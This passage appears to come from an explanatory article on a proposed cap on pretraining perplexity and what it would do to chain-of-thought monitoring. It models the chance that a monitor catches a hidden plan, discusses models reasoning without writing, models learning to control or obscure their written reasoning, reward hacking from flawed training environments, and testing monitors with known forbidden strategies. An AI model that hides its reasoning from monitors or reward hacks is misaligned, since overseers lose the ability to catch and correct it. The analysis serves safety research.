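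Kaplan argues that companies under a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

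The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki's proposal already includes other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss but also measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's additional measures would have detected the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but only after OpenAI had built o3. He also wants outside evaluators to work within the companies.

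### What a cap would do to monitoring

OpenAI's November study makes the choice harder. Lower perplexity helps models reason without writing, which is a reason to limit how low it can go. But such a limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can help models control what they write.

Suppose a model forms a plan that its developer would want to stop. A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches it with probability

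w × h × m

where w is the chance that the model has to write the plan down in order to carry it out, h is the chance that it then writes it openly, and m is the chance that the monitor recognizes what it reads. If all three are 0.9, the monitor catches 73% of such plans. If better pretraining lowers w to 0.5, it catches about 41%. If a cap keeps w at 0.9 but extra reinforcement learning lowers h to 0.5, it also catches about 41%. The cap helps monitoring only if it protects w by more than the response to it damages h.

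The evidence that w is falling is fairly strong, given the jump from 6 to 40 minutes of unwritten mathematics. The evidence about h is mixed. In the March tests, models with more reinforcement learning had less control over their reasoning. A company that can't improve its base model may get more out of it by letting it think for longer, and the 2025 studies found longer reasoning easier to monitor. So a cap could even make models more transparent, provided the extra reinforcement learning doesn't teach them to control what their reasoning says.

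Developers also seem to have more ways to repair h than w. Fine-tuning on clear explanations and rewarding informative reasoning both made small models more readable. Developers have no comparable way to force a model to write out its reasoning on a problem it can solve without doing so, although a monitor with access to the model's internal activity might not need the written reasoning. A cap on perplexity doesn't fully protect w either, because OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning.

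Kaplan's concern goes beyond monitoring. Flawed environments can teach a model to reward hack, which is a problem even if the model's reasoning is readable. If companies responded to a cap by building environments faster than they could check them, they might have more misconduct to catch, even if the monitors caught the same share of it.

A limit could instead depend directly on the share of forbidden strategies that monitors catch. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI, and a minimum catch rate would put that into practice. A company could have agents carry out known forbidden strategies and count how many its monitors miss. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 independent cases with no misses. However, the test would cover only strategies that people had thought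 of in advance, and a capable model may find others.
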